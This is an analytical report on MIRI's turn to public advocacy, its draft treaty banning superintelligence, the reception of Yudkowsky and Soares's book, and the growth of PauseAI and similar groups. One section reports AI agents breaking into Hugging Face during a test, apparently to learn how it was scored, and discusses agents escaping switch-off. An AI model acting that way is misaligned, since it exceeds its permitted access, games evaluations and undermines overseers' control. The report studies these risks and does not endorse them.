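Demski planned to continue what he calls the tiling agents programme. He wants to know under what conditions an AI system that can rewrite itself or build a successor would preserve the properties that make it safe. The hard part is that the successor may be more intelligent than the system that builds it, so the builder cannot predict in detail what it will do and has to trust it on general grounds, such as an understanding of its goals. MIRI was working on a similar problem ten years earlier.

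Demski's complaint was about MIRI's secrecy, not its politics. Years of secretive research had left him feeling somewhat burned out. People at MIRI had always had the idea that if the researchers came up with something good enough, "something would happen", but he never knew what. He also thought secrecy slowed the work, because nobody outside could correct it. He intended to publish more and hold some of his research calls in public.

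When MIRI stopped paying for agent foundations, Demski kept doing it without a salary, so the salary cannot have been his only incentive. Enjoyment and his belief that the work matters may have played a part. Several people inside and outside MIRI had also advised him to continue roughly what he was doing rather than pivot. This makes him a poor example of a researcher who refused to become an advocate, since the people around him seem not to have wanted him to try.

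Less is known about the others. Demski wrote that MIRI had eliminated the team, but two of its mathematicians, Eisenstat and Fallenstein, still held research posts there in 2026. Either they stayed on individually or they came back. The *ALTER Israel 2024 Mid-Year Update* reports that a sister project, ALTER-US, hired Alex Appel and another researcher in mathematical AI safety while MIRI was moving away from the field, although neither was on MIRI's published staff list. People at MIRI still speak well of the old team. In the discussion of MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, an employee called the team a "slam dunk" for its time and credited it with ideas that have become basic to how people in AI discuss agency. The same employee compared MIRI to the ship of Theseus, whose planks are all replaced until it is unclear whether it is still the same ship.

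### Learning to write for strangers

At the start of 2024, the communications team consisted of Bensinger, who had done the job largely alone since 2014, and Duleba, who had joined full-time in September 2023. They had hired three more people by the end of April. Stewart had taught maths and programming and done research at AI Impacts. Howe and Rogero came as writers with experience of teaching difficult ideas to ordinary audiences. None of the agent foundations researchers joined the team.

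The new writers agreed with MIRI's senior staff that AI would probably kill everyone and that the world needed to halt its development, but the two groups disagreed about how to write for readers. The senior staff had spent years arguing with clever critics and knew the many ways such people can misunderstand MIRI's argument, while the writers knew how quickly a technical argument loses everyone else. Each group often doubted that the other's approach would work, and by spring Duleba had concluded that the disagreement was a major obstacle to finishing anything.

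A retreat in August settled some of the disagreement. Duleba then interviewed people who knew varying amounts about AI to see where they got stuck, and Rogero tried out services that quickly test messages on large numbers of people. This was a sensible way to resolve a dispute about audiences, but Howe says it mostly produced new hypotheses that still needed testing. He says the writing itself was the year's biggest difficulty. MIRI wanted text that was approachable to strangers but still met its own standards of precision and bluntness, and the team made many false starts. Trouble with web developers and changes of strategy along the way added to the delay. The new website missed its 2024 launch dates and appeared in early 2025.

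An outside supporter of the new strategy commented on the June 2024 newsletter that MIRI had produced relatively little for its size and talent, and expected to be fairly disappointed if that had not changed within three to six months. Howe admitted that some of the staff were disappointed too. For 2025, the team planned to err toward publishing on time, even when it was not fully satisfied with the work.

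These troubles help to explain why hiring was hard. MIRI needed people who could write extremely well, whose arguments its own researchers would accept as valid, and who sincerely agreed with its conclusion. Few people have all three qualities. A skilled campaign writer may be happy to use a persuasive but invalid argument, and many people who can follow the logic don't believe that extinction is likely. An ordinary charity can hire a press officer who is merely sympathetic, but this was much harder for MIRI because it had staked its reputation on candour.

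After the book came out, MIRI tried to recruit faster. In *MIRI Comms is hiring* (2025), it sought two to eight more communications staff within three months. The roles included a social media manager, a director of media outreach and an analyst to find out which messages confused people. Most salaries would fall between $80,000 and $160,000, but MIRI also invited a national media figure worth $500,000 a year to get in touch. The staff page from the following spring lists six communications employees who do not appear in Howe's account of 2024. Four are generalists, and none has the title of spokesperson.

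The larger team has changed what MIRI publishes. In 2026 its writers and analysts started AI StopWatch, a news service that appears seven days a week and covers jobs, robots and privacy as well as extinction. MIRI hoped that readers who came for its honest opinions on ordinary AI news would also listen to its view of the long-term danger. This is very different from its approach in 2013, when it left most outreach to universities.

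### The Technical Governance Team

The other new team is closer to MIRI's old work. Thiergart founded it in February 2024, a month after MIRI published her dissent from the new strategy. Stewart's April announcement listed only her and Barnett as members and set a target of five to eight people by the end of the year. The team planned to look for weaknesses in existing proposals, such as the Responsible Scaling Policies in which AI companies set out the precautions they will take as their models grow more capable. It also planned to advise policymakers and design rules that might still work as AI approached human intelligence.

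The members came from varied backgrounds, according to MIRI's *Team* page for the group. Barnett has a master's degree in physics and joined MIRI to work on alignment. Thiergart had helped pioneer activation steering, a technique that changes a model's behaviour by altering the numbers inside it while it runs. Scher earned a psychology degree, did alignment research and supervised student projects before joining in July 2024. Abecassis was the lead designer of the strategy game *Teamfight Tactics* and then studied competition between the United States and China with Thiergart as his mentor.

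The team's early output was mostly replies to officials. MIRI's *May 2024 Newsletter* (2024) reported a submission to the United Nations and others to US agencies on AI models whose weights anyone can download and on how the government buys AI. In 2025 the team published a research agenda about the "off-switch" that MIRI wanted governments to build. In one paper, the team compared four ways governments might respond to AI that is about to surpass humans, and concluded that only a halt avoided an unacceptably large risk of catastrophe.

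The team then drafted a treaty that would stop dangerous AI advances while leaving people free to use today's safe applications. Scher, Abecassis and Barnett proposed it in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026), written with Brian Abeyta, also of MIRI. The draft first circulated in late 2025.

The treaty would cap the amount of computation that anyone may use to train an AI system. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single arithmetical step such as one multiplication. The total for a training run is roughly

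number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of capacity in use × seconds of training.

In a hypothetical example, 1,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations per second would perform about 10^24 operations if they ran at 40% of capacity for 30 days. Their maximum, at full capacity, would be about 2.6 × 10^24. An inspector who knows how many chips a company owns can work out the largest system it could have trained in a month, even if the company lies about what it did.

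This is why the draft relies on tracking AI chips. Inspectors must verify how owners use the chips as well as count them, because the same chips can train a forbidden model or run a permitted one for customers. Scher acknowledged in a talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (2025), that it is difficult to tell benign AI from dangerous AI.

A cap on computation also weakens as methods improve. If researchers learned to get the same performance from a tenth of the computation, a developer could stay under the limit and still build something it was meant to prevent. The draft would therefore also ban research that advances toward superintelligence or would make the treaty harder to verify. This is probably its most intrusive part, because governments can count chips in a warehouse much more easily than they can find out what researchers are working on.

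Scher's talk proposed an international body that would monitor AI development and enforce the ban on large training runs. States would impose the final sanctions. According to MIRI's *Summary*, the first of the draft treaty's fifteen articles forbids signatories to develop or deploy superintelligence, or to let anyone under their jurisdiction work toward it. Signatories need not enforce this on countries outside the treaty, but they must "assist, or not impede, reasonable measures" to do so. States could impose sanctions and restrict assets. The twelfth article recognises their right, if nothing else works, to carry out narrow cyber or military operations against a facility developing superintelligence. The team has turned Yudkowsky's line in TIME about attacking a rogue datacenter into a treaty clause with conditions.

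Scher and colleagues think the agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, though new capabilities or methods could make it less effective. They concede that the political will to adopt it does not exist. Their view that it would be sufficient is a judgment about an untested design. If the required limits get tighter every year, a draft that would have worked in 2025 may need rewriting by the time a government wants it.

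The team's daily work is plainly analysis, but MIRI's campaign also uses the results. In 2026 a workshop at the International Conference on Machine Learning accepted six of the team's papers, and most of the team's members would fit in at a university department. But MIRI said it wrote the draft treaty to answer a common objection to campaigners, that a worldwide halt is impossible. Since the second half of 2024 the communications writers have helped edit the team's papers, and the two groups now start working together earlier. The question the team studies also matters mainly if the campaign succeeds.

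Its members have begun to speak for MIRI on larger matters too. In 2026 Scher wrote a post for MIRI about the extinction threat, which he said had only recently become known in the policy world. Bourgon, Soares and Yudkowsky endorsed it on MIRI's behalf.

### How many researchers changed their own work?

Eight people in the table did research at MIRI before 2023 or shaped its research while running it. Soares and Yudkowsky became public advocates, and Barnett moved to technical governance. Demski, Eisenstat and Fallenstein stayed in research. The later work of Garrabrant and Benson-Tilsen is unclear. Three of the eight therefore changed what they did, and only two of those took up advocacy in the ordinary sense. The total would be five if Garrabrant and Benson-Tilsen had both turned to campaigning, but nothing in MIRI's newsletters or staff lists suggests that they did.

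MIRI still does some alignment research. Besides Eisenstat and Fallenstein, Max Harms has the title of researcher. But MIRI announced no alignment papers in its June 2026 update, and in a job advertisement it described its efforts as largely split between technical governance and communications. After leaving, Duleba said that alignment research had never stopped at MIRI but was a much smaller part of its work, and declined to say how many people did it.

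The explanation that new people did the new work fits MIRI's staff well but its leadership badly. The leaders who chose the new strategy adopted it themselves, then hired others to carry it out. Temperament is one plausible reason so few researchers followed. Technical governance attracted several people with a background in alignment, including Barnett, Scher and Thiergart, perhaps because it let them keep writing papers about hard problems. Soares moved from agent foundations to public communication, but he spent years in management in between. None of the five mathematicians on the old staff list is known to have made that move.

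Differences in skill would also explain this pattern. Someone who has spent ten years on mathematical logic has no particular advantage in writing a newsletter, and a manager who wanted good newsletters would hire a teacher. Since MIRI seems not to have asked its mathematicians to campaign, we can infer little from their choices about whether they would have been willing to.

Duleba, who moved from advocacy to research, is the best evidence that temperament played a part. As MIRI's first communications manager after its turn to public communication, she built the communications team and helped Yudkowsky through the writing and launch of the book, but then had too little to do. On 1 January 2026 she began full-time alignment research, the kind of work MIRI had left to take up advocacy, and studied the ideas of the independent researcher John Wentworth. She said she had always been better suited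 to mathematical problems than to communicating with most people. When she described the change, she was still waiting to hear whether she would get a grant.

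## What did the book argue, and how was it received?

The book was Duleba's last big project at MIRI. Little, Brown published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in the United States on 16 September 2025. MIRI had called it the institute's "major attempt" to warn the policy world and the public about AI in a newsletter two months earlier, also titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The book is short, at about 60,000 words according to Soares's *Eliezer and I wrote a book*, and many chapters open with a parable. Its first part explains why superintelligence would be dangerous, the second tells a story about one way it could kill everyone, and the third argues for stopping it.

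The book's title leaves out a condition of its argument. In a passage that MIRI reprinted for its donors, Yudkowsky and Soares claim that everyone on Earth will die if anyone builds superintelligence with anything remotely like current techniques and the present understanding of AI. They add that they are not exaggerating for effect. The claim therefore allows that someone could build superintelligence safely after a long pause, or that nobody will manage to build it.

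### From training to extinction

The argument begins with how companies make AI. Programmers write ordinary software line by line, so when it misbehaves they can look for the faulty line. An AI model instead consists of numbers set by training, so Yudkowsky and Soares say such systems are "grown, not crafted". When one model threatened a New York Times reporter and another called itself "MechaHitler", the developers had no faulty line to fix.

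This part of the argument has the most direct evidence, though not everyone accepts it. A veteran programmer writing in the online magazine Persuasion thinks AI has made computers more transparent than ever, because a user can click on the word "thinking" and read how a chatbot is interpreting a request. But the network also produces that text, and people can't learn what the network's numbers do by reading it.

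Training also tends to produce systems that pursue goals, according to the book. A system that keeps trying after a setback will do better on many tasks than one that gives up, so training strengthens whatever makes a system keep trying. The book uses "wanting" to mean steering toward an outcome, whether or not the system feels anything. It bases this argument on how training works.

Yudkowsky and Soares then argue that developers cannot choose the system's goals. Developers can reward behaviour they like, but many different goals could produce the same good behaviour in training and lead to very different behaviour later, when the system has more options. They think it "vanishingly unlikely" that a superintelligence's goals would match human values. They compare training with natural selection, which favoured ancestors who ate energy-rich food and left people with a taste for sweetness.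 People now also satisfy that taste with sweeteners that contain almost no energy.

The book's argument depends heavily on this analogy with evolution. The analogy shows that a selection process can produce desires that differ from what it selected for, but not how often or by how much. People who like artificial sweeteners, for example, still mostly eat food. Developers can also examine a model and change how they train it, which evolution could not do.

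Finally, the book argues that a superintelligence with other goals would defeat humanity. It would not have to hate anyone, because it would want the resources that people need to live. The book supports this with the familiar comparison to playing chess against a much stronger program. MIRI has better evidence that AI would not stop at human ability. In Go, AI went from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the strongest within a year. AlphaGo Zero started with no knowledge of the game and surpassed all human players in three days. Transistors can also switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire.

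Machines have plainly surpassed human skill at Go. But Go has fixed rules, and a program can play itself millions of times to learn from its mistakes. Nobody can run wars or drug trials that way, so a machine might gain much less from its speed in those areas.

Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics*, a review from the University of Texas, found the book's fairy tales, parables and science fiction entertaining and generally plausible on their face. The reviewers also thought that Yudkowsky and Soares were badly handicapped in supporting their claims, since nobody knows whether or when superintelligence will arrive, or how it would work. That criticism seems fair, because the evidence is strongest on how companies build AI today, and Yudkowsky and Soares rely more on analogy as their argument turns to human extinction.

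### What the authors want people to do

Yudkowsky and Soares ask for the worldwide halt that MIRI was already seeking. They might exempt narrow systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and does not threaten anyone's existence. They ask political leaders, scientists and ordinary readers to speak up about the danger. When the book was published, MIRI posted a tentative, annotated treaty on the book's website. This was an early version of the Technical Governance Team's draft.

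Soares defends acting before anyone has proof. The Tech's *Nate Soares makes the case against artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that he opened a talk at Harvard by imagining mad scientists who claim to be breeding incredibly intelligent "razor crabs" to control factories and weapons. You might laugh at first, he said, but you should probably worry once they start to make progress. This is a good argument for taking a stated plan seriously, but it depends on the audience already seeing superintelligence as something like a razor crab, since someone who sees it as a new kind of medicine would want progress.

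### Promoting the book

*MIRI Comms is hiring* acknowledges that MIRI organised its 2025 communications work around the single goal of a successful book launch. MIRI had roughly seven full-time communications staff that year, including both authors, and they neglected some routine work.

The campaign began with people who already knew MIRI. Anyone who ordered early could attend an online conversation between Soares and the popular blogger Tim Urban, or a later question session with both authors. MIRI also ran a contest to design advertisements. One employee who did not work on the book wrote *Consider Preordering If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for the Effective Altruism Forum, and told members who found Yudkowsky's other writing arrogant that the book was measured and not condescending. On publication day, MIRI published discussion questions in *"If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" release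 day!* (2025) and offered to help reading groups find facilitators and perhaps free copies.

The endorsements were aimed well beyond this circle. MIRI listed Jack Shanahan, a retired three-star general who had run the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, and Jon Wolfsthal, who had advised the Obama administration on nuclear security. The Nobel-winning economist Ben Bernanke, the biologist George Church and Yoshua Bengio also supplied quotes. Public support came from people as far apart politically as the actress Whoopi Goldberg and Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist.

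Some endorsements of Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* do not imply agreement with its title. On the book's website, the security expert Bruce Schneier calls it "sober but highly readable" and describes the risks as "very real". Suzanne Spaulding, formerly of the Department of Homeland Security, says the issue demands attention. Someone who thought extinction fairly unlikely could have made either statement.

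MIRI put longer answers in a large online supplement with resources for each chapter, and later relied on other people's films to reach new audiences. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours made a video of the book's disaster scenario, and the YouTube channel Rational Animations adapted its tenth chapter, on why alignment is so difficult. In March 2026, MIRI (2026) asked supporters to buy tickets for *The AI Doc*, a documentary about AI and its dangers, and said it might help pay if anyone wanted to buy out a cinema. Two MIRI staff gave interviews for the film, but MIRI did not help make it. MIRI later reported the film-makers' estimate that the film had sold about 80,000 tickets in ten days, which would be more than a typical documentary sells in its whole run, but admitted that it had not reached "a critical mass".

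### How well did it sell?

The book entered two New York Times bestseller lists dated 5 October 2025. The LessWrong post *IABIED is on the NYT bestseller list* gives its positions as seventh in combined print and e-book nonfiction and eighth in hardcover nonfiction. The post credits much of the community as well as Yudkowsky and Soares, and MIRI later said the book might never have made the list without such help. The ranking therefore partly reflects how well MIRI could mobilise people who already agreed with it.

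MIRI's accounts of the launch include these positions but not the number of copies sold. A commenter on the LessWrong post noticed how few Amazon reviews the book had and wondered what a place on the list implied. Another suggested that the main value of being listed was commercial, because bookshops order more copies of listed titles.

According to MIRI, by June 2026 the book was also on sale in Spanish, Italian, Bulgarian, Dutch, Korean, Portuguese and Japanese, with German and Mandarin editions expected later that year. The Mandarin edition matters particularly to MIRI's strategy because a worldwide halt would need China's agreement.

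According to its publisher, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* was named a best book of the year by the New Yorker and the Guardian and an Editors' Choice by Booklist, a magazine for librarians. This is a good reception for a small research institute's first book for general readers. But MIRI wanted the book to change government policy, and many bestsellers have no such effect.

### Reviews in newspapers and magazines

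In December 2025 MIRI correctly described journalists' reactions as often polarised. David Shariatmadari of the Guardian found the book clear but its conclusions hard to accept, and recommended it to anyone who cares about the future. Tom Whipple, science editor of The Times of London, found its claims credible but hoped they were wrong. In the Spectator, Paul Wood called for an end to the AI race.

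Other reviewers were scathing. Stephen Marche compared the book to a Scientology manual in the New York Times. Adam Becker wrote in the Atlantic that the authors were sincere but had failed to make an evidence-based scientific case. In the Washington Post, Grace Byron judged the book a polemic with vague instructions.

Some reviewers enjoyed the book but were not persuaded by it. Ian Leslie wrote in the Observer that it was a lot of fun, but he was not convinced that superintelligence was imminent or would probably destroy humanity. Jacob Aron of New Scientist found the book extremely readable but its argument "fatally flawed". Steven Levy of Wired thought the book's scenarios were too bizarre to be true, but could not be sure they were wrong.

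Even people close to AI safety disagreed about the writing. Transformer's *Book Review* said the book should be a wake-up call but was "such a chore to read". The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* set the quality of the writing aside. Its reviewer thought that when a book says we are all going to die, the only question that matters is whether it is correct.

### Is "everyone dies" too certain?

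Many people who worry about AI object more to the book's certainty than to the direction of its argument. *Book Review*, a strongly sympathetic post on LessWrong, agrees with the title except that it would add "probably" before "dies". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of AI companies' claims, wrote in the Times Literary Supplement that things were worrying but "not nearly as worrying as the authors suggest". In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review for the national security site Lawfare, Kraus (2025) treated the matter as still open.

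The argument has four steps: AI is grown, it will pursue goals, these will be the wrong goals, and it would win. If a reader gives each step a 90% chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are, the whole argument has a 0.9^4, or about 66%, chance of being true. To reach 96%, the reader would need to be 99% confident of every step. A defender can object that dividing an argument into steps invites people to doubt each one separately, when there may be many routes to the same disaster.

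In a February 2026 survey, 59 leaders and thinkers attending a summit on existential risk gave a median estimate of 25%, and a mean of 34%, for human extinction or permanent loss of control before 2100. The book's much higher estimate is conditional on someone building superintelligence with present methods, so the figures aren't directly comparable. A respondent could agree completely with Yudkowsky and Soares and still answer 25% if they expected governments to intervene or progress to stall. The survey does suggest that much of the field has more hope than they do of somehow escaping disaster.

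MIRI's wording varies. The book says everyone will die. MIRI's longer statement of its position calls human extinction "the expected outcome", and its introduction to the treaty in May 2026 says MIRI considers catastrophe the most likely result. The last claim is much easier to defend, and it would be enough to justify drastic action.

In Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, Scott Alexander observes that MIRI and the advocates of modest steps both sincerely believe what they say, and both happen to think that saying it is the best public relations. If MIRI is right that bluntness works better, adding "probably" might make the book's title less forceful, but leaving it out lets a critic dismiss the whole book by showing that extinction is not certain.

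Collier reviewed the book in *More Was Possible* for Asterisk, a magazine with roots in effective altruism. She thought it more accessible than Yudkowsky and Soares's earlier work but significantly less coherent, with examples that do not quite make sense and premises that they never fully explain. Her harshest criticism was that they persistently fail to update their priors, the beliefs they held before the latest evidence. By MIRI's own account, Yudkowsky reversed his view of superintelligence around 2003 and MIRI reversed its view of public outreach in 2023, which is a partial answer to that criticism. But neither reversal was a response to how modern AI systems work, which was closer to Collier's point.

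### Can today's AI tell us about superintelligence?

*Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, finds no detailed account in the book of how modern AI works, why advanced versions could be dangerous and why current safety methods would probably fail. The reviewer, who knew that prominent AI researchers had signed the 2023 statement on extinction, had looked forward to the book and wanted such an account.

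Yudkowsky and Soares had reasons to leave much of this out. They were writing a short book for people with no technical background, and they put the complications online. Their main claim is also about what happens if someone builds superintelligence, so it could be true even if today's methods took another fifty years to produce it.

Timing matters a great deal to the policy, though. If superintelligence were fifty years away, governments could wait for better evidence before halting anything. MIRI says it would be uncomfortable ruling out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and moderately surprised if it were still twenty years away. A reader could reject this forecast and still accept everything the book says about goals and conflict.

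A related objection is that progress will be gradual, so developers would see smaller failures first and learn from them, as engineers did with aircraft. The article in Persuasion makes a version of this case, though it is a reply to Andrea Miotti, not a review of the book. Miotti, the head of ControlAI, had called in the same magazine for a treaty banning superintelligence. The writer argues that computers have helped to program themselves for decades, with each new programming language doing more of the work, and that almost every real process of improvement eventually levels off.

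He may be right, but that is not very reassuring unless AI levels off near human ability. If AlphaGo Zero had stopped improving the day after it passed every human player, people would still lose to it. In their chapter on why alignment is difficult, Yudkowsky and Soares respond to the hope of learning from small failures. They argue that developers can only practise on systems too weak to overpower them, but the method has to work the first time on one that is strong enough to do so. This is their best reply to the gradualists, but it depends on how different the two kinds of system would be. If each generation closely resembled the last, lessons from the weak systems might carry over quite well.

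### Could the treaty work?

Levy found the book's remedy even more improbable than the idea of software murdering everyone. MIRI's answer is the draft treaty, which its team followed with articles on limits to computing power, enforcement, and historical precedents for defensive coalitions between states (MIRI, 2025). At an online forum in April 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders made supporters' favorite comparison, to the nuclear treaties of the Cold War. Governments signed those treaties after two atomic bombs had shown the danger, whereas MIRI wants an agreement before any comparable demonstration. MIRI itself says a great deal must happen before world leaders even start to coordinate.

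Persuasion's sceptic also thinks a ban would do harm. AI could help someone design a deadly virus, for example, but it could also help scientists produce a vaccine quickly, and a ban meant to prevent the first might also prevent the second. The exception for narrow AI partly answers this objection, since a system like AlphaFold could continue to help biologists, but whatever a more capable general system might have contributed would still be lost. Yudkowsky and Soares would accept that loss, and anyone who shares their estimate of the danger probably should too.

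### Did the book persuade anyone?

MIRI can show that the book got attention. The authors spoke on CNN, NPR, the *Ezra Klein Show* and many other outlets, and people viewed their interviews and appearances millions of times. But people can watch an interview without being persuaded. Persuasion is harder to measure, and in December 2025, after the launch, MIRI was still looking for someone to measure it.

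The best attempt so far is *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). Greg Kestin, who held the conversation with Soares at the Harvard talk in March, wrote it with Soares. They gave the audience the same questionnaire before and after an event with a talk, a two-sided discussion and questions, and could match the answers of 89 people. Afterwards, the median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would cause human extinction or severe disempowerment was 70%, and 96% agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority.

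A median of 70% is very high, but it doesn't show how much these people's views changed. They had chosen to attend an evening event about the book, so some were probably worried already. They also answered with Soares's arguments fresh in their minds, so we learn little about what they would say a month later. The question covered severe disempowerment as well as extinction, so even people who gave high answers may not have agreed that everyone would die. Because the respondents heard Soares in person, the survey also provides no direct evidence about people who only read the book.

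Some people in AI safety think the book has disappointed. One researcher thought it had changed public perceptions much less than *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues. He said he was not confident in this view and was angry with Yudkowsky at the time. A MIRI employee agreed that *AI 2027* had had more visible impact so far, but was more optimistic about the book's future because it was still selling and was being used in university courses.

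MIRI called the launch a success but said it was early to judge the book's impact with confidence. Its staff found that both strangers and friends knew more about the issue and took it more seriously, and that conversations with policymakers had become meaningfully more productive within a year. Various members of Congress told MIRI that the book had influenced their thinking. These reports are encouraging, but they may overstate the book's influence, because politicians are often polite to authors and people who found the book ridiculous had less reason to meet them. When a commenter on MIRI's fundraiser asked how to judge its plans, the reply cited the book as some evidence that MIRI could succeed at unfamiliar work. The book is reasonable evidence that MIRI can launch a book, but weaker evidence that it can do other unfamiliar work.

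Harvard Law School's *A Conversation with Nate Soares* (2026), an announcement for another of his talks, says that people have cited the book in the US Congress and the House of Lords. Representative Brad Sherman held up a copy during a hearing in January 2026 and mentioned it in February when he announced legislation to keep AI controllable. MIRI welcomed his bill but said that international coordination was necessary. Sherman apparently took the warning seriously, but his proposal fell well short of the remedy in the book. In April Sanders, whom Soares and Yudkowsky had helped to brief, said that the Senate had held "no serious discussion about this existential threat".

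Neil deGrasse Tyson did accept the remedy. At the end of the debate he hosted with Soares on the panel, he emphatically endorsed a treaty banning superintelligence. His support could bring MIRI more attention and perhaps persuade more people, but he has no authority to commit a government to a treaty.

Donors took the clearest action. MIRI had told them that the book had cost far more to produce and promote than it earned, and would not bring in any net income. Its December 2025 fundraiser, the first in six years, raised $3.4 million against a target of $6 million, including $1.6 million in matching money. According to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026), about 195 of the roughly 350 donors were new, and they gave 38% of the money raised from individuals. Early in 2026 an anonymous donor added $2.9 million, and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of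 Facebook, gave $10 million. MIRI does not say that the book prompted any of these gifts. They arrived after the book's launch, so they could not have paid for the work and were at most a reward for it.

### The runaway agents of 2026

The book had to rely on fairly minor examples of AI misbehaviour. A more serious one came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack.

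MIRI has connected this and similar incidents to its message. A post in *MIRI updates* says that the global conversation on AI has begun, and cites a series of "rogue AI incidents", the resignation of the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon, and calls from AI chief executives and over a thousand employees for a possible slowdown. MIRI has also given away 1,000 e-book copies. The incidents support the claim that developers cannot reliably control what they have trained, and make that claim much less dependent on parables.

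They are weaker evidence that a superintelligence would want something incompatible with human life, or that it would win. METR thought the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to understand how the test was scored. A sceptic could also point out that people discovered the attack and OpenAI moved to contain the agents, which is how gradualists expect developers to learn. MIRI replied in a later memo that people can switch off an agent only while it depends on them, and that agents will probably soon be able to sustain themselves.

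## How did PauseAI and similar groups grow?

MIRI left protests and grassroots organising to others, who started from almost nothing. The Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit, had published the pause letter in March 2023, but its signatories didn't have to do anything more. Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in Utrecht, in the Netherlands, two months later, and he needed volunteers.

According to PauseAI's *About Us*, Meindertsma put his job on hold because he could no longer ignore the existential risks from AI. PauseAI's first public action was a protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. He recruited members through a server on Discord, an online chat service, and held weekly group calls. Volunteers in other countries then started handing out leaflets or contacting politicians, often on their own. Foot (2026), in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*, reports that the first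 British protest took place that year outside Google DeepMind's London office. Alistair Stewart organised it, and only Joseph Miller joined him.

PauseAI often timed its protests to coincide with summits. *Updates from Campaign for AI Safety 6* (2023) mentions international protests on 21 October 2023 and another protest planned for Bletchley Park, where the British government was about to host the first AI Safety Summit. In an early announcement, *Tomorrow the largest AI safety protest ever*, PauseAI promised events in seven places across six countries. In May 2024, before a summit in Seoul, it coordinated protests in thirteen countries. For the French summit in February 2025, it added protests in Kenya and the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

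Covering thirteen countries took few people. Slashdot's *How Do You Protest AI Development?* quotes a WIRED reporter who watched a group of mostly young men rehearse chants outside a government department in London that May. One person suggested "Later?" as the response to "When do we want it?" before the group settled on "Now!"

In June 2025 PauseAI held PauseCon, its first training conference, for about 60 volunteers in London. It also protested outside DeepMind, accusing the company of breaking its safety commitments. On 28 February 2026 PauseAI UK and a new group called Pull the Plug led a march past the London offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google. PauseAI (2026) called it the largest protest ever to focus specifically on AI.

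The fastest growth came later that year, after the Hugging Face attack and after Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, warning that superintelligence could kill everyone by the end of the decade. PauseAI organised protests in Paris, London and Berlin in the week of his warning. On 21 November PauseAI UK marched to Downing Street, the British prime minister's residence. Marchers carried placards calling AI an extinction threat, according to Anews' *London protest calls for stricter AI regulation amid growing safety concerns* (2026). One marcher compared a ban on superintelligence to the worldwide ban on the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, the Russian newspaper Подмосковье сегодня reported in *«Поставьте ИИ на паузу». У резиденции премьера Британии прошел митинг против ИИ*. Two weeks later Pull the Plug marched separately with the climate group Extinction Rebellion (Mills, 2026, *Extinction Rebellion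 Targets Downing Street Over AI*).

### How the groups differ

Under the treaty that PauseAI proposes, an international agency would decide when developers could safely build more powerful systems. A large enough group of countries could also veto the release of a superhuman AI, so countries that feared missing out on the benefits could demand a share. PauseAI leaves the details to others and generally relies on MIRI for draft treaty texts. It campaigns through legal protests, petitions, and letters and visits to politicians.

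PauseAI is a federation of national chapters that adopt the same mission, public positions and code of conduct, and decide almost everything else for themselves. The global team owns the name and can stop a chapter from using it if the chapter contradicts the shared positions. Until late 2025, the leadership consisted of about twenty people, a different subset of whom attended each meeting. A small paid team under Maxime Fournes has since replaced them, and Meindertsma now chairs the board.

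PauseAI US, led by Holly Elmore, makes the same central demand as the PauseAI federation. The two are separate organisations that cooperate informally, although PauseAI still lists PauseAI US among its national chapters. In 2026 PauseAI US had roughly 30 local groups and hoped to reach about 75 by the end of the year. It refuses to work with AI companies, and Elmore recommends "moralizing, confrontational advocacy". A MIRI employee who attended its 2026 conference in Washington found that phrase somewhat at odds with the lobbying workshop, which taught volunteers to talk politely and professionally with congressional staff. The organisers then arranged such meetings for at least sixty people.

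ControlAI, which wants a treaty banning superintelligence, has professional staff brief legislators one at a time, so it depends much less on protest turnout. It has also campaigned to sway the public. Before the Bletchley summit it ran a publicity campaign in London and published a poll with YouGov, in which 60% of respondents in Britain supported a global ban on AI smarter than humans. Advocates commissioned that poll, and agreeing with a survey question takes little effort, but the result still contrasts sharply with the handful of people who protested in London the following May.

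Stop AI rejects a pause and has demanded that the US government permanently ban AGI development, shut down OpenAI, and close any other company building AGI. Its members use civil disobedience, such as blocking the entrance to OpenAI's offices. UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026) reports that two leading Stop AI activists, Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, met through PauseAI and bonded over the idea of civil resistance, which PauseAI does not allow. In mid-2025 Stop AI invited newcomers to weekly meetings in bars in San Francisco and Berkeley.

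Pull the Plug, by contrast, began with concern about the harm AI does now. Harry Atkinson, a former story editor in the film industry, set it up with Frieda Lurken, a co-founder of Extinction Rebellion, according to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*. They want legally binding citizens' assemblies to decide how companies develop AI. Pull the Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* complains of surveillance, misinformation, copyright theft and the environmental damage from data centres, and does not mention extinction. A Guardian report, reprinted as Formosa Deportiva's *Pull the plug*, put the group's membership at about 300 in October 2026. Some members had recently interrupted a technology industry dinner at which an Nvidia executive was due to speak.

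### How many people turned up?

London has had the largest AI protests of any city since 2023, according to Miller, who now directs PauseAI UK. The counts below are rough figures from journalists and organisers.

| Date | London protest | Attendance | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | PauseAI, outside DeepMind | 2 | Miller, quoted by Foot |
| May 2024 | PauseAI, outside a government department | About 20 | WIRED, quoted by Slashdot |
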